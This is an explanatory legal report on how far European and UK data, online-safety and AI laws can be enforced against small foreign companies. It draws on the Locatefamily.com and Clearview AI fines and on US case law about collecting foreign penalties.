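# How far extraterritorial AI rules can be enforced against small foreign actors

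## What the rules claim to cover and what it takes to enforce them

Many laws on data, online content and artificial intelligence apply to companies outside the country that made them, which lawyers call extraterritorial scope. The best known is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. The United Kingdom kept a near-identical version after leaving the EU. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 has a similar reach over websites that carry their users' posts, as does the EU's AI Act of 2024 over AI systems. A web forum in the United States or a two-person app studio in Canada can have duties under these laws without an office, an employee or a bank account in Europe.

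Legislators can write an extraterritorial rule in a sentence, but getting a distant company to obey it is much harder because a regulator's inspectors and a court's bailiffs cannot act across the border. Enforcement is hardest against small foreign actors, meaning companies or people with few staff, modest revenue, and no office, assets or legal representative in the territory whose law the regulator is applying. Large technology groups based outside Europe, by contrast, usually have subsidiaries, staff and income there that a court can reach.

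Some of the relevant cases involve bigger firms, among them Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer. They are included because, as in the small cases, little or nothing of the company was within European regulators' reach.

### Making a rule and compelling obedience

International lawyers distinguish between two powers of a state. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules about conduct, including conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, and a state may not exercise it on another state's territory without that state's consent.

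The usual authority on a state's power over conduct abroad is the *Lotus* case, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. A French ship and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas, people aboard the Turkish ship had died, and Turkey prosecuted a French officer under Turkish law. France objected that Turkey had no right to punish what a Frenchman did on a French ship. The court sided with Turkey. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, draws the modern rule from the judgment: a state is largely free to make rules about what happens abroad, but it may not use its power in any form on foreign soil unless a treaty or custom permits it. Turkey respected that limit because its authorities arrested the officer in Turkey. British authorities have no such opportunity to arrest the owner of an American forum who never travels to the UK.

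The ban on acting abroad follows from the equality of states. If Dutch inspectors could search an office in Ohio, the American authorities would no longer decide who uses public force there, and American inspectors could claim the same right in Rotterdam. The ban also covers acts less intrusive than a search. Kastlová's study, which the European Data Protection Board commissioned but which gives her own views, cites the data protection scholar Christopher Kuner for the point that one state may not even investigate in another to enforce its own administrative law. The company's agreement is not enough, because the consent has to come from the state. Data protection authorities, the national regulators that enforce the GDPR, are part of the state for this purpose, and Article 55 of the GDPR separately limits each authority's powers to its own member state.

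The two powers are connected, since a foreign court that thinks a rule overreaches has a reason not to help enforce it. Kastlová thinks the GDPR is vulnerable here. The most plausible basis for its reach is the effects principle, under which a state may regulate conduct abroad that has effects at home. The accepted version of that principle requires the effects to be substantial, but the GDPR requires only that a company target people in the EU, however few. In the GDPR's defence, several other countries claim similar reach for their own privacy laws, the GDPR protects fundamental rights, and harm that once required someone's physical presence can now come from anywhere. Kastlová acknowledges these arguments but still calls the law's reach "controversial at best".

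Commentators disagree about whether a rule that nobody can enforce abroad is worth having. Omer Tene and Christopher Wolf of the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, warned in 2013 that overreach would bring the law into disrepute. In 2002 the EU's data protection authorities had already advised applying the older European rules to foreign websites only where there was a reasonable prospect of enforcement. Kastlová objects that this leaves regulators to make a judgement that legislators should have made and that regulators lack the capacity to make. Kuner sees the GDPR's reach mainly as a way of putting foreign companies on notice, while the scholar Dan Svantesson calls it "bark jurisdiction". Both accept that a rule without a credible threat of enforcement can still work because companies care about their reputation. Reputation is a weaker incentive for small foreign actors than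 for well-known companies, since a website with an anonymous owner may have no reputation in Europe to protect.

### Whom the three laws cover from abroad

Article 3(2) of the GDPR applies to a company outside the EU when it offers goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU, or when it monitors their behaviour there. The person's location at the time matters, not their nationality. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, gave worked examples in guidelines adopted in 2019. Under these, the GDPR covers an American start-up with no presence in Europe whose mapping app guides tourists around Paris and Rome, but not a bank in Taiwan whose local customers include some German citizens.

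The GDPR covers an offer only if the company intended it for people in the EU. Being able to open the company's website from Europe is not enough. Regulators look for signs such as prices in euros, delivery to EU addresses, a .de domain or paid search advertising aimed at an EU country. In one of the EDPB's examples, the GDPR covers a Turkish website that prints family photo albums, takes euros, works in French, Dutch and German and posts the albums to a handful of EU countries. In another, a Swiss university's master's degree is open to applicants from anywhere and falls outside the GDPR, while the summer course it advertises at German and Austrian universities falls inside. The GDPR applies to particular activities, so it can cover some of an organisation's work and not the rest.

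The monitoring test does not expressly require intention, but the EDPB reads "monitoring" as implying that the company has some purpose in collecting and reusing the information, so not every logged visit counts. Behavioural advertising, tracking by cookies, location tracking for marketing and apps that report on a user's health can all qualify. An American consultancy that tracks shoppers in a French shopping centre by their phones' Wi-Fi signals can also be covered, even though the shoppers are not its customers. A company can therefore fall under the GDPR by profiling people in Europe, without selling anything to anyone there.

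UK law reaches further in one respect. Section 4 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* covers search services and "user-to-user" services, where people encounter what other users post, if they have "links with the United Kingdom". A service has such links if it has a significant number of UK users, if the UK is one of its target markets, or if people in the UK can use it and there are reasonable grounds to believe that its content presents a material risk of significant harm to them. Section 4 gives no figure for a significant number. Under the last test, a forum whose owner never considered the UK can come under the Act because of what its users post. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, confirms in its *Overview of regulated services* that the Act can apply wherever a service is based or registered.

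Section 204 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also lets Ofcom demand documents that a company keeps abroad and require a person who is abroad to attend an interview. In practice, nobody abroad compels people there to comply. Ofcom can make the demand from London, but it cannot send an officer to Delaware, for example, to collect the files.

The AI Act's terms come from product safety law. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one able to do many different tasks) and puts it on the market under their own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in their work. Article 2 applies the Act to providers anywhere who place a system or general-purpose model on the EU market, and to providers and deployers outside the EU when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

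The rule on output is the broadest of these tests. *The 'Bouncing Ball' Effect of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Yusifli, 2024) gives the example of an employer outside the EU that uses an AI system to monitor and evaluate workers inside it. The employer would be a deployer under the Act even if the software ran on a server in Singapore and nobody in Europe ever logged in. The article does not require that the provider knew where the output would go. Recital 22, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, is narrower and refers to output "intended to be used in the Union". Recitals help courts interpret an article but do not replace it, so a small developer whose customer forwards a result to Paris cannot be certain of being outside the Act.

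The Act does not cover systems that exist solely for scientific research, and private individuals who use AI for personal purposes have no duties as deployers. Systems under free and open-source licences are also exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the Act's transparency rules. The Act has no exemption for small actors. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the duties on high-risk systems and lightened some burdens for smaller firms, but it did not change the paragraph that defines who the Act covers. The scope rules of the GDPR and the Online Safety Act contain no exemption by headcount or revenue either, though coverage under the Online Safety Act depends partly on the number of UK users.

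EU legislators foresaw that some of these companies would be hard to reach, so they required foreign companies to appoint a representative, a person or firm inside the EU whom authorities can contact. The GDPR imposes this duty on companies that Article 3(2) brings into scope, but exempts foreign public bodies and processing that is occasional, unlikely to put people at risk and free of large-scale use of sensitive data. A law firm or consultancy can represent several companies at once under service contracts. The AI Act similarly requires non-EU providers of high-risk systems to appoint an authorised representative. According to Yusifli, this representative verifies that the system conforms, keeps the paperwork for ten years and cooperates with the authorities, and can end the arrangement if the provider breaks the rules.

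A representative gives regulators less leverage over a foreign company than it might seem. The EDPB's view is that regulators may address their orders and fines to the GDPR representative, but that the representative does not become liable in the company's place. It answers only for a few duties of its own, chiefly keeping records and supplying information. Appointing one does not give the company an establishment in the EU either, so the company may face several national authorities at once. It cannot use the GDPR's "one-stop shop", which lets a firm with a European establishment deal mainly with a single authority. A company that appoints a representative is also probably one that would have answered regulators' letters anyway. The Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com, a website that published people's contact details, €525,000 for not having a representative.

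### The four steps of a case

Whichever law applies, a regulator with a case against a company abroad must find the company, notify it, order it to do something or fine it, and then make it comply or pay. A case can fail at any of these steps.

To find the company, a regulator must establish who runs the service and where. It can demand records and inspect premises at home, but abroad it needs the other state's consent, either for the particular case or under an agreement. Kastlová advises asking the local privacy authority, which can help only within its own powers. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American privacy enforcer, has memoranda with the Dutch and Irish authorities, but they are not binding and cover only conduct that is unlawful in both countries. An operator who conceals their name can stop a case at this stage, before any legal question arises.

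Notifying a company is nearly a formality when it has a representative in place. Without one, the regulator may have only an email address, and the recipient can dispute that an email counts as notice. According to Katten's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void*, a law firm's commentary, the American message board 4chan argued that Ofcom's emailed notices had no legal effect in the United States because they bypassed the US-UK treaty on legal assistance. This was a litigant's argument, and the judge dismissed the suit on a different ground. But foreign courts usually require proper notice before they will recognise a decision, so defective notice can still cause problems after the regulator has done all the other work.

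Issuing an order or a fine is the easiest step, since the regulator can do it from its own office and the target may be unable to block it in its home courts. Ofcom, the British regulator, imposed £520,000 in penalties on the American site 4chan in 2026, and 4chan and Kiwi Farms, another American forum, asked a federal court in Washington to stop Ofcom. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed the case in September 2026 because Ofcom, as an arm of a foreign state, has sovereign immunity.

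The court also did not promise to help collect the money. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes the judge's remark that for companies with no presence abroad, enforcement "likely means enforcing any judgment in the United States", where they could seek the protection of American courts. The judge did not need this remark to reach the decision, and it addresses where a dispute over collection would take place but not who would win. Byrne, who is 4chan's lawyer, overstates it by treating it as a preview of Ofcom's defeat.

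Jurisdiction to enforce becomes decisive when a regulator tries to make a company comply with its order. If the company has assets in the regulator's territory, the authorities can seize them, but a small foreign actor by definition has none there. The company may pay or comply voluntarily. If it doesn't, the regulator can turn to the courts of the company's home country. Those courts have no general duty to carry out a foreign regulator's decisions, and in most places they follow the penal rule, under which they refuse to collect another country's fines.

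The remaining route, access restriction, requires no action on foreign soil. The authorities order or ask others, such as internet providers, app stores or payment firms, to cut a service off from the country's users. When those firms are inside the territory, the state is using its power at home and does not need the consent of the foreign company's government. The restriction leaves the foreign company to decide how to respond.

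### What counts as success

Payment of fines is an incomplete measure of enforcement, though press coverage tends to rely on it. By that measure the British record is poor. Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that companies had paid two of the eleven fines issued under the Online Safety Act since March 2025, according to a report by the political website Guido Fawkes cited in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). However, four of the sites had blocked British visitors, which is a different outcome from ignoring Ofcom entirely. Three others were running unchanged. This account is second-hand and does not explain the other two unpaid fines.

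Four outcomes should be counted separately: the company paid the fine, it changed its conduct, it left the market, or others cut off its access. One case can produce several of these. A case that produces none has failed, even if the fine was large.

Payment is the easiest result to verify, but it is the weakest evidence that the law has protected people, because a company can pay and carry on as before. Changed conduct is closest to the law's purpose but often the hardest to confirm. An outsider can see whether a website has added an age check but can rarely tell whether a company has deleted a database. Even when a change is visible, the law may not have caused it, since companies often alter their products for commercial reasons.

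A service usually leaves a market by geo-blocking, which means refusing to serve users who appear to be in that country. How well this protects people depends on the law. The Online Safety Act is meant to protect people in the UK from what they encounter online, and a geo-block gives them most of that protection, except for those who disguise their location. Under the GDPR's monitoring test, the people at risk may not be users of the service, so blocking users may not protect them. For example, a company that has collected photographs of millions of Europeans would still have those photographs after refusing every European customer.

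When domestic firms cut off access to a foreign company's service, the company may have done nothing, and anyone who gets around the block can still use the service as before. A block therefore shows the regulator's power over domestic firms more than its power over the foreign company.

None of these counts would include a company that followed the rules before any regulator wrote to it. The Brussels effect, the spread of EU rules beyond the EU's borders, is de facto when companies adopt the EU's standard for their customers worldwide and de jure when other states copy the EU's rules into their own law. Yusifli, writing about the AI Act and employment, compares the Act's influence abroad to a ball that bounces lower each time it lands, and expects countries with ties to the EU to feel the second or third bounce.

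## Locatefamily.com and the collection of European fines in American courts

Locatefamily.com publishes people's addresses and phone numbers so that visitors can trace lost relatives or anyone else. Many of the people listed never signed up and do not know how their details got there. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, received numerous complaints and found that the site had not complied with requests to erase data, according to the law firm Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Company 525,000 EUR for Failure to Designate EU Representative*. The authority fined the site €525,000 in December 2020 for not designating an EU representative and published the decision in May 2021.

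The authority fined the site only for having no representative in the EU, which Article 27 of the GDPR requires, and not for publishing the addresses. According to its press release, *Fine of 525,000 euros for Locatefamily.com* (2021), people found it hard to get their data deleted because the site had nobody in the EU for them to contact. A missing representative is also much easier to prove from the Netherlands than anything about how a foreign website gathered its data, though relying on this ground caused trouble later.

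The decision gave the site until 18 March 2021 to appoint a representative. After that, it would owe a periodic penalty of €20,000 for every two weeks of delay, up to €120,000, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Locatefamily.com Fined EUR 525,000 for Failure to Appoint an EU Representative* (2021). Twelve weeks of delay would therefore bring the total, including the €525,000 fine, to €645,000.

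The threat had no visible effect. On 13 May 2021, eight weeks after the deadline, there was no evidence that the site had appointed anyone, according to the Herefordshire & Worcestershire Chamber of Commerce's *Dutch DPA imposes fine of €525,000 on Locatefamily.com* (2021). In November 2023 the Dutch authority was still asking how it could collect the fine.

Even the operator's home country is uncertain. Kastlová treats the company as American, while Prighter, a firm that sells representative services, presumed in its *Commentary on the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposing a fine* that it was Canadian. The operator said it was outside the EU and had no business relationships there, according to the software vendor Clarip's *Dutch DPA Fines a Non-EU Website €525,000 for Failure to Comply*. Kastlová refers in a footnote to similar cases in which a regulator "cannot even ascertain the identity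 of the company".

### What a representative would have added

If the site had appointed a representative, the Dutch authority would have had somewhere to send its letters but, because a representative's liability is limited, no one else to pay the fine. The EDPB reworded its guidelines on this point after the draft, and the final version describes regulators as initiating enforcement "through" a representative. Mondaq's *EDPB adopts final version of guidelines on the territorial scope*, a legal commentary, takes this to mean that the representative is a conduit.

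The commentary notes that limiting representatives' liability encourages local firms to offer the service. If representatives were liable for their clients' fines, few would take on a website with an anonymous owner and a file of complaints, and such a website could not comply with Article 27 even if its owner wanted to. But because of the limit, appointing a representative gives a regulator no assets to seize.

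The same authority had more success in 2014, when it threatened to fine WhatsApp under the older Dutch privacy law for also failing to appoint a representative. WhatsApp set up an establishment in Ireland before the fine became final, so it no longer needed a representative. But WhatsApp was growing fast and had millions of European users, so it already had strong reasons to open an Irish office, and the fine added one more. Locatefamily.com had no comparable business in Europe to protect.

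Luxembourg's authority, faced with a similar problem, did not issue a decision against the two American companies involved, Apollo and RocketReach. According to Vink (2021) in *Enforcement of EU data protection law against non-EU companies*, both were collecting and selling a Luxembourg resident's personal data. Neither gave a satisfactory answer when the resident requested access, so the resident asked the authority to order them to comply. The authority replied that it had "no means of action" against an American company with neither an establishment nor a representative in the EU.

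The Austrian privacy group noyb appealed, arguing that this reasoning would let a company escape the GDPR by staying outside the EU, appointing no representative there and ignoring regulators' letters, according to Fox Rothschild's *NOYB Appeal Keeps Spotlight on Extraterritorial GDPR Enforcement*. The objection is sound but limited. Luxembourg's authority could not compel anyone in the United States, but it could have issued an order from its own office, as the Dutch authority did. Such an order has some value because regulators can act on it if the company ever acquires assets in the EU. Until then, the complainant in Luxembourg is in much the same position as the people listed on Locatefamily.com.

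### Why an American court would refuse to collect the fine

The EDPB has commissioned three studies on enforcement abroad. Milieu Consulting completed the first, on the UK, California and China, in November 2021, and the board published it as *Study on the enforcement of GDPR obligations* (2023). The second, Kastlová's 2024 report, uses the Locatefamily fine as its test case. The Dutch authority wanted to know what legal options it had to collect the money, whether a decision would be easier to enforce once a Dutch court had upheld it or the time for appeal had run out, and whether it mattered if the breach counted as a civil or a criminal offence.

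Kastlová starts from the fine's legal status as an administrative act, meaning a decision by the executive rather than a court. Collection therefore depends on a treaty or, if there is none, on the law of the country where the money is.

The United States has not joined any treaty on enforcing foreign court judgments. It signed the Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 but had not ratified it when Kastlová wrote. Ratification would do little to help regulators, because the convention excludes administrative matters and "privacy", a term whose scope is unclear.

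Whether American courts will collect foreign fines is mostly a matter of state law. Twenty-nine states, including California, Delaware and New York, have adopted the 2005 version of a uniform statute on foreign money judgments, and nine others use the 1962 version. Both versions cover final judgments for a sum of money but exclude taxes, fines and other penalties. The remaining states reach the same result through case law, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, summarises in a treatise called the *Restatement*. The 1987 edition said only that courts "are not required" to enforce foreign penalties, but the 2018 edition says that courts do not enforce them unless a statute or international agreement authorises it.

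Chief Justice Marshall stated the penal rule in 1825, when he wrote that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another". Judges have since justified it by saying that they do not want to advance a foreign government's interests or offend that government by reviewing its public law, and that they distrust foreign criminal procedure.

The rule covers only penalties, and the Supreme Court set the test for what counts as one in *Huntington v. Attrill* in 1892. A judge asks whether the foreign award is meant to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to a person whom the wrongdoer injured. Neither the award's name in its home country nor its classification as civil or criminal settles the matter. A Dutch judgment upholding the fine would have the same punitive purpose as the fine itself. The answers to the Dutch authority's additional questions are therefore discouraging.

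The 2005 statute still lets courts use comity, the respect that one country's courts show for the acts of another, to recognise foreign judgments it does not cover. But Kastlová knows of no case in which an American court used comity to enforce a foreign penalty, and the Locatefamily fine would be a weak first case. Fifteen American states had passed general consumer privacy laws by April 2024, which might support an argument that Americans and Europeans share some values, but none of those laws contains a duty like Article 27. The argument might be possible if the fine were for selling health records, but she thinks an attempt to enforce such a fine would probably fail too.

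Kastlová also corrects the Milieu study on two points. The study suggested that American courts might be able to recognize foreign government decisions under the "act of state" doctrine. That doctrine stops courts from questioning what a foreign government does on its own territory, but it does not help the government collect money in the United States. The study also discussed regulators' investigative powers abroad without addressing the need for the other state's consent.

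English courts are no more likely to enforce European fines. The leading textbook, *Dicey, Morris & Collins*, states that they cannot hear an action to enforce a foreign state's penal, revenue "or other public law". This rule is broader than the American one, since no American court has refused to enforce foreign public law as a category.

### Foreign decisions that American courts did recognise

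American courts sometimes give effect to the decisions of foreign agencies, but none of the three examples Kastlová analyses involved an agency trying to collect a penalty.

The most useful case for regulators is *Alberta Securities Commission v. Ryckman*, which an Arizona appeals court decided in 2001. The commission, a Canadian financial regulator, found after hearings that Ryckman had committed securities fraud, and banned him from trading. It did not fine him, but it ordered him to pay almost $500,000 towards the cost of the investigation. It then filed the order with an Alberta court, and under local law the filing gave the order the force of a judgment. The Arizona court recognised it. The money was owed to a government agency, so a regulator can apparently recover money in the United States if the money is not a punishment. Still, the Arizona court was recognising a court judgment,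 and Ryckman had had hearings much like a trial, with a right of appeal.

In *Rosenthal* (1962), a New York court went further and enforced an administrative order directly. German authorities had awarded money to a former German national, then revoked the award and demanded repayment. The defendant argued that an administrative order was not a judgment. The court replied that the order had become binding when he failed to challenge it in the German courts, and that its object was reparation, not "vindication of the public justice". It distinguished an earlier case, *Philadelphia v. Cohen*, in which another New York court had refused to enforce a tax assessment because the debt was a tax, not because an agency had assessed it.

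In *Petition of Breau* (1989), New Hampshire's supreme court accepted the findings of a Canadian body that had revoked a teacher's licence for lack of good moral character. The case involved no money, and the teacher had passed up two chances to appeal in Canada.

These decisions suggest that an American court would refuse to enforce the Dutch fine mainly because it is punitive, not because an agency imposed it. The court might well accept the agency's findings if the operator had received notice and could have gone to a Dutch court.

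The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes California, considered a threatened French penalty in *Yahoo! v. LICRA*. French anti-racism groups had sued Yahoo because its auction site carried Nazi memorabilia, which French criminal law prohibited. A French court ordered Yahoo to block French users from the listings and threatened a penalty for each day of delay. Yahoo partly complied, then asked an American court to declare the French orders unenforceable. In 2006 the Ninth Circuit declined to decide, because the French court had never imposed a penalty and it was unclear whether Yahoo was still in breach. The court did remark, however, that it was "exceedingly unlikely" that any American court would enforce such a penalty, which would have gone to the French government rather than to the groups that sued.

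The remark was not necessary to the outcome, so it does not bind later courts, though Kastlová reasonably treats it as a strong indication of how they would rule. She also reads the decision as exempting only compensation for injured parties from the rule. A later Ninth Circuit decision, which her report does not cover, is less strict.

### A French periodic penalty in California

Yves Sicre de Fontbrune acquired the rights to Christian Zervos's photographs of Picasso's works. Alan Wofsy, an American art editor, reproduced some of them in two books that he offered for sale in Paris. In 2001 a French appeal court awarded de Fontbrune 800,000 francs in damages and banned Wofsy from using the photographs. It backed the ban with an *astreinte*, a French periodic penalty, of 10,000 francs for each breach. Copies of Wofsy's work later turned up in a French bookshop, and in 2012 a French judge set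 the *astreinte* due at €2 million. De Fontbrune then sought to enforce that judgment in California.

The trial court dismissed his claim on the ground that the astreinte was a penalty. In *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2016) the Ninth Circuit reversed. It conceded that the astreinte was a hybrid, since the French court had awarded damages separately and the €2 million did not measure any loss. It then applied the four factors that California courts use to decide whether an award is penal:

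- Purpose: the French court wanted to protect de Fontbrune's copyright, not to punish a wrong against the public.
- Recipient: the money went to de Fontbrune and not to the French state.
- Proceedings: he won it in a civil action, although French law also provides criminal penalties for infringement.
- Amount: the judge had discretion over the sum, so it was not a mandatory fine or a multiple of the damages.

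The court compared the astreinte to an American civil contempt order, which pressures someone to obey a court for the benefit of the other party. It also cited a 2009 decision by France's highest civil court. In that case, an American court had ordered a man involved in a fraud to cooperate with the official tracing his assets or pay $100 a day, doubling daily. The total reached about $13 million, and the French court held it enforceable because it was in substance an astreinte.

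American courts can therefore enforce a European periodic penalty, but the Dutch one would probably fail the California test. Like de Fontbrune's, it was meant to secure compliance, in this case by making the site appoint a representative, and not simply to punish past conduct. Since no single factor is decisive, a lawyer could argue for enforcement on that basis. But the Dutch penalty enforced a duty to the public, in administrative proceedings, and the money would go to the state. The case for enforcing the €525,000 fine is weaker still, because the fine lacks that forward-looking purpose.

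Winning the point about penalties did not get de Fontbrune paid either. The trial court next ruled against his family, who had taken over the case after his death. It found the judgment "repugnant to U.S. public policy protecting free expression" because French law has no equivalent of fair use, the American exception that permits some copying, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *De Fontbrune v. Wofsy* (2022). The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling too in 2022, because it was "highly debatable" that fair use would have protected Wofsy, who had the burden of proof, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fair Use, the First Amendment, and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments*. But it sent the case back for the trial court to consider whether Wofsy had received proper notice in France and whether the judgment involved fraud, according to Midpage's case summary, *Vincent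 de Fontbrune v. Alan Wofsy*. Nine years after the claim began in California, the courts still had not settled whether Wofsy must pay.

### What a regulator or complainant can still try

Kastlová advises regulators to stop pursuing fines against companies with no European assets unless the company is likely to pay voluntarily, and she suggests several alternatives.

People whose data a company has misused can sue for compensation in a European court and try to enforce the judgment in the United States. American courts are fairly generous with foreign compensation judgments and presume in favour of recognising them. But they will check that the European court had jurisdiction by American standards, which require the defendant to have had "minimum contacts" with the place where the case was heard. Kastlová thinks it "highly questionable" that gathering public data about Europeans and putting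 it online would be enough. The Supreme Court has expressly left open how the test applies to business over the internet.

The rules on jurisdiction also give companies a reason to stay away. A company that ignores a European case can still dispute the court's jurisdiction when someone tries to enforce the judgment in America, but one that defends itself in Europe without raising the objection has probably lost it for good. An American court can also refuse to enforce a judgment that offends public policy, and the operator of a site that publishes accurate addresses would certainly make that argument on free speech grounds. Few people would pay lawyers in two countries to recover modest damages over a website listing.

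Following De Fontbrune's example, someone listed on Locatefamily.com might obtain a civil order to remove the listing, backed by a periodic penalty payable to that person. Such a penalty would meet the California test much better than anything a regulator could impose, though the problems of jurisdiction and cost would remain.

Regulators themselves could follow Alberta's example and ask for the costs of their investigation. According to Kastlová, an American court would require a final decision, a fair procedure with notice and a real chance to appeal, a non-punitive award, and no conflict with constitutional rights. She also suggests having a European court confirm the decision first, but even then calls the prospects "uncertain at best". An order to do something, such as delete data, would have to meet similar conditions, and the American court would choose the remedy. Recovering costs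 would make ignoring a regulator more expensive, though it would not directly protect anyone's privacy.

A European regulator could also refer the case to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as Italy's authority has done with Clearview AI. The FTC would bring its own case under American law, usually for an "unfair or deceptive" practice, rather than collect the European fine. It can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. The US SAFE WEB Act of 2006 also lets it gather evidence for a foreign regulator if the conduct resembles something that American law prohibits, the foreign regulator would help the FTC in return, many people are at risk of injury and helping would not harm the American public interest.

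The Dutch authority fined Locatefamily.com for not appointing a representative, which American law does not require of foreign websites. The authority had signed its memorandum with the FTC in 2019, before the decision, but could not use it here because both countries must prohibit the conduct. A complaint that the site had broken its own promises about deletion, if it had made any, would have fit much better. Regulators who expect to need American help should therefore choose a breach that an American official would recognise.

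The FTC can do more if the company has joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, a 2023 scheme under which American companies promise to follow privacy principles so that they can receive data from Europe. The FTC can enforce those promises. But membership is voluntary, and a company that avoids European regulators has little reason to join. Kastlová notes that Locatefamily.com had not joined.

The mutual legal assistance agreements between the EU, its member states and the United States are binding, unlike the memoranda, but they cover criminal matters. An administrative authority can use the EU-US agreement only if it expects its investigation to lead to a prosecution or a referral to prosecutors. That could help against an operator whose conduct is a crime, such as fraud or blackmail, but not against one who has only failed to appoint a representative.

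### Cooperation between regulators

Most of these alternatives depend on foreign regulators being willing and able to help. The third EDPB study, *Report on International data protection enforcement cooperation* (Kastlová, 2025), examined whether they are, drawing on replies from 18 authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and in countries with an EU adequacy decision. The European Commission issues such a decision when it finds that a country protects personal data well enough for it to flow there freely.

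Half of the authorities reported at most one formal case of cooperation with a regulator outside the European Economic Area in the previous five years. Most could in theory use their investigative powers on behalf of a foreign regulator, but none had ever done so. The EU considers these countries to have good privacy laws, so cooperation elsewhere is unlikely to be better.

Some of the reasons are legal. France's authority can help with investigations only under a binding agreement that the foreign ministry has concluded, Switzerland's needs a guarantee that the other side would do the same, and Canada's can share information only about conduct that resembles a breach of Canadian law. Other reasons are practical, such as one authority having a single inspector and no international department. Kastlová also thinks that some regulators read their own powers too narrowly. Article 50 of the GDPR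 already directs them to help foreign counterparts, for example by passing on complaints and assisting with investigations, and doesn't require a further agreement.

The UK and Canada have done the most. Their authorities jointly investigated the genetic testing company 23andMe in 2024 and 2025, shared the work of gathering evidence and wrote together to the trustees handling its bankruptcy. But 23andMe was a well-known company, and both regulators had enough at stake to share the cost. Two authorities seem less likely to make the same effort over a website with an anonymous owner.

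Respondents repeatedly complained that they had no legal means of enforcing their decisions abroad. About a third said they would benefit from help with this, including help notifying the company. A 1977 European convention already allows one state to ask another to deliver official documents, but only ten countries have ratified it, and the Netherlands, the UK and the United States are not among them.

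Kastlová recommends that governments negotiate treaties to recognise or help enforce each other's decisions. Her model is competition law, where authorities have detailed agreements on sharing information and gathering evidence for each other. She also suggests that the European Commission write commitments to cooperate into its adequacy decisions. This may be the EU's best way to secure cooperation, because countries value the free flow of data and the Commission can ask for something in return. It would not help in countries without an adequacy decision, such as China, where a regulator has to rely on measures it can take at home.

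## Clearview AI and its unpaid European fines

European regulators could easily locate Clearview AI, a Delaware company with a New York address and a chief legal officer who talks to reporters. Regulators in at least seven European countries have found it in breach of the GDPR, and five of them fined it. Clearview has more money and better lawyers than the operator of Locatefamily.com, but like that operator, it had no office, staff or assets in Europe when it was fined.

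### How the service works

Clearview uses programs called scrapers to copy photographs from public websites. Software discards the pictures without faces and turns each remaining face into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that similar faces have similar numbers. The company stores each picture with its web address, any caption, the name on a linked social media profile and, in a few cases, the place where it was taken.

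A police officer uploads a photograph of an unknown person, and the system compares the photograph's vector with the stored ones. It returns up to 120 similar pictures, marked green or amber by how close the match is, with links to the pages they came from. The officer decides whether they show the same person. These details come from findings of fact in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the main British judgment on the company.

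Clearview's database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022. By 2024 it held 50 billion, according to *Extraterritorial enforcement of the GDPR in light of Clearview AI's recent fine* (2024), a commentary by the consultancy Privacy Company. Clearview sells searches to police forces, national security agencies and their contractors. Its clients in 2022 were in the United States and countries such as Brazil, Mexico and Panama. The GDPR treats face vectors as sensitive data, which companies may use only on narrow grounds, and the people pictured had not agreed to Clearview's use of their images.

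### The decisions

Germany found a breach, according to Privacy Company, but did not fine the company. Six other countries decided as follows:

| Country | Date | Fine | Order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data | Unpaid in April 2025, data still held |
| UK | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 | Stop using UK residents' data and delete it | Under appeal |
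| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete the data and stop collecting it | Unpaid in April 2025, notice not delivered |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying | Delete the data and stop collecting it | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Austria | May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data and appoint a representative | No known compliance |
| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end the breaches, with penalties of up to €5.1 million | Final, unpaid in April 2025 |

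The evidence on payment comes mainly from *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and its Italian partner IrpiMedia. They found that Clearview had paid nothing. They put its EU penalties at roughly €100 million, which matches the table if the Dutch non-compliance penalties have reached their maximum.

Clearview did not respond at any stage of the procedure brought by France's authority, the CNIL. It did not answer a formal order in 2021 or attend a hearing the next year. The later €5.2 million was an *astreinte*, the kind of periodic penalty that de Fontbrune tried to collect in California. It would probably fail the test that de Fontbrune's *astreinte* passed, because it is payable to the French state for a breach of a public duty.

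The Dutch authority's legal grounds were broader than in the Locatefamily case. EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists the missing representative as one breach among several, alongside the lack of a lawful basis and the use of sensitive data. Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost the right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands' DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports that the company's chief legal officer, Jack Mulcaire, called the decision "unlawful" and "unenforceable". Without an appeal, no Dutch court will rule on whether the decision was lawful. His claim that it is unenforceable has held up so far, since American courts do not collect foreign penalties.

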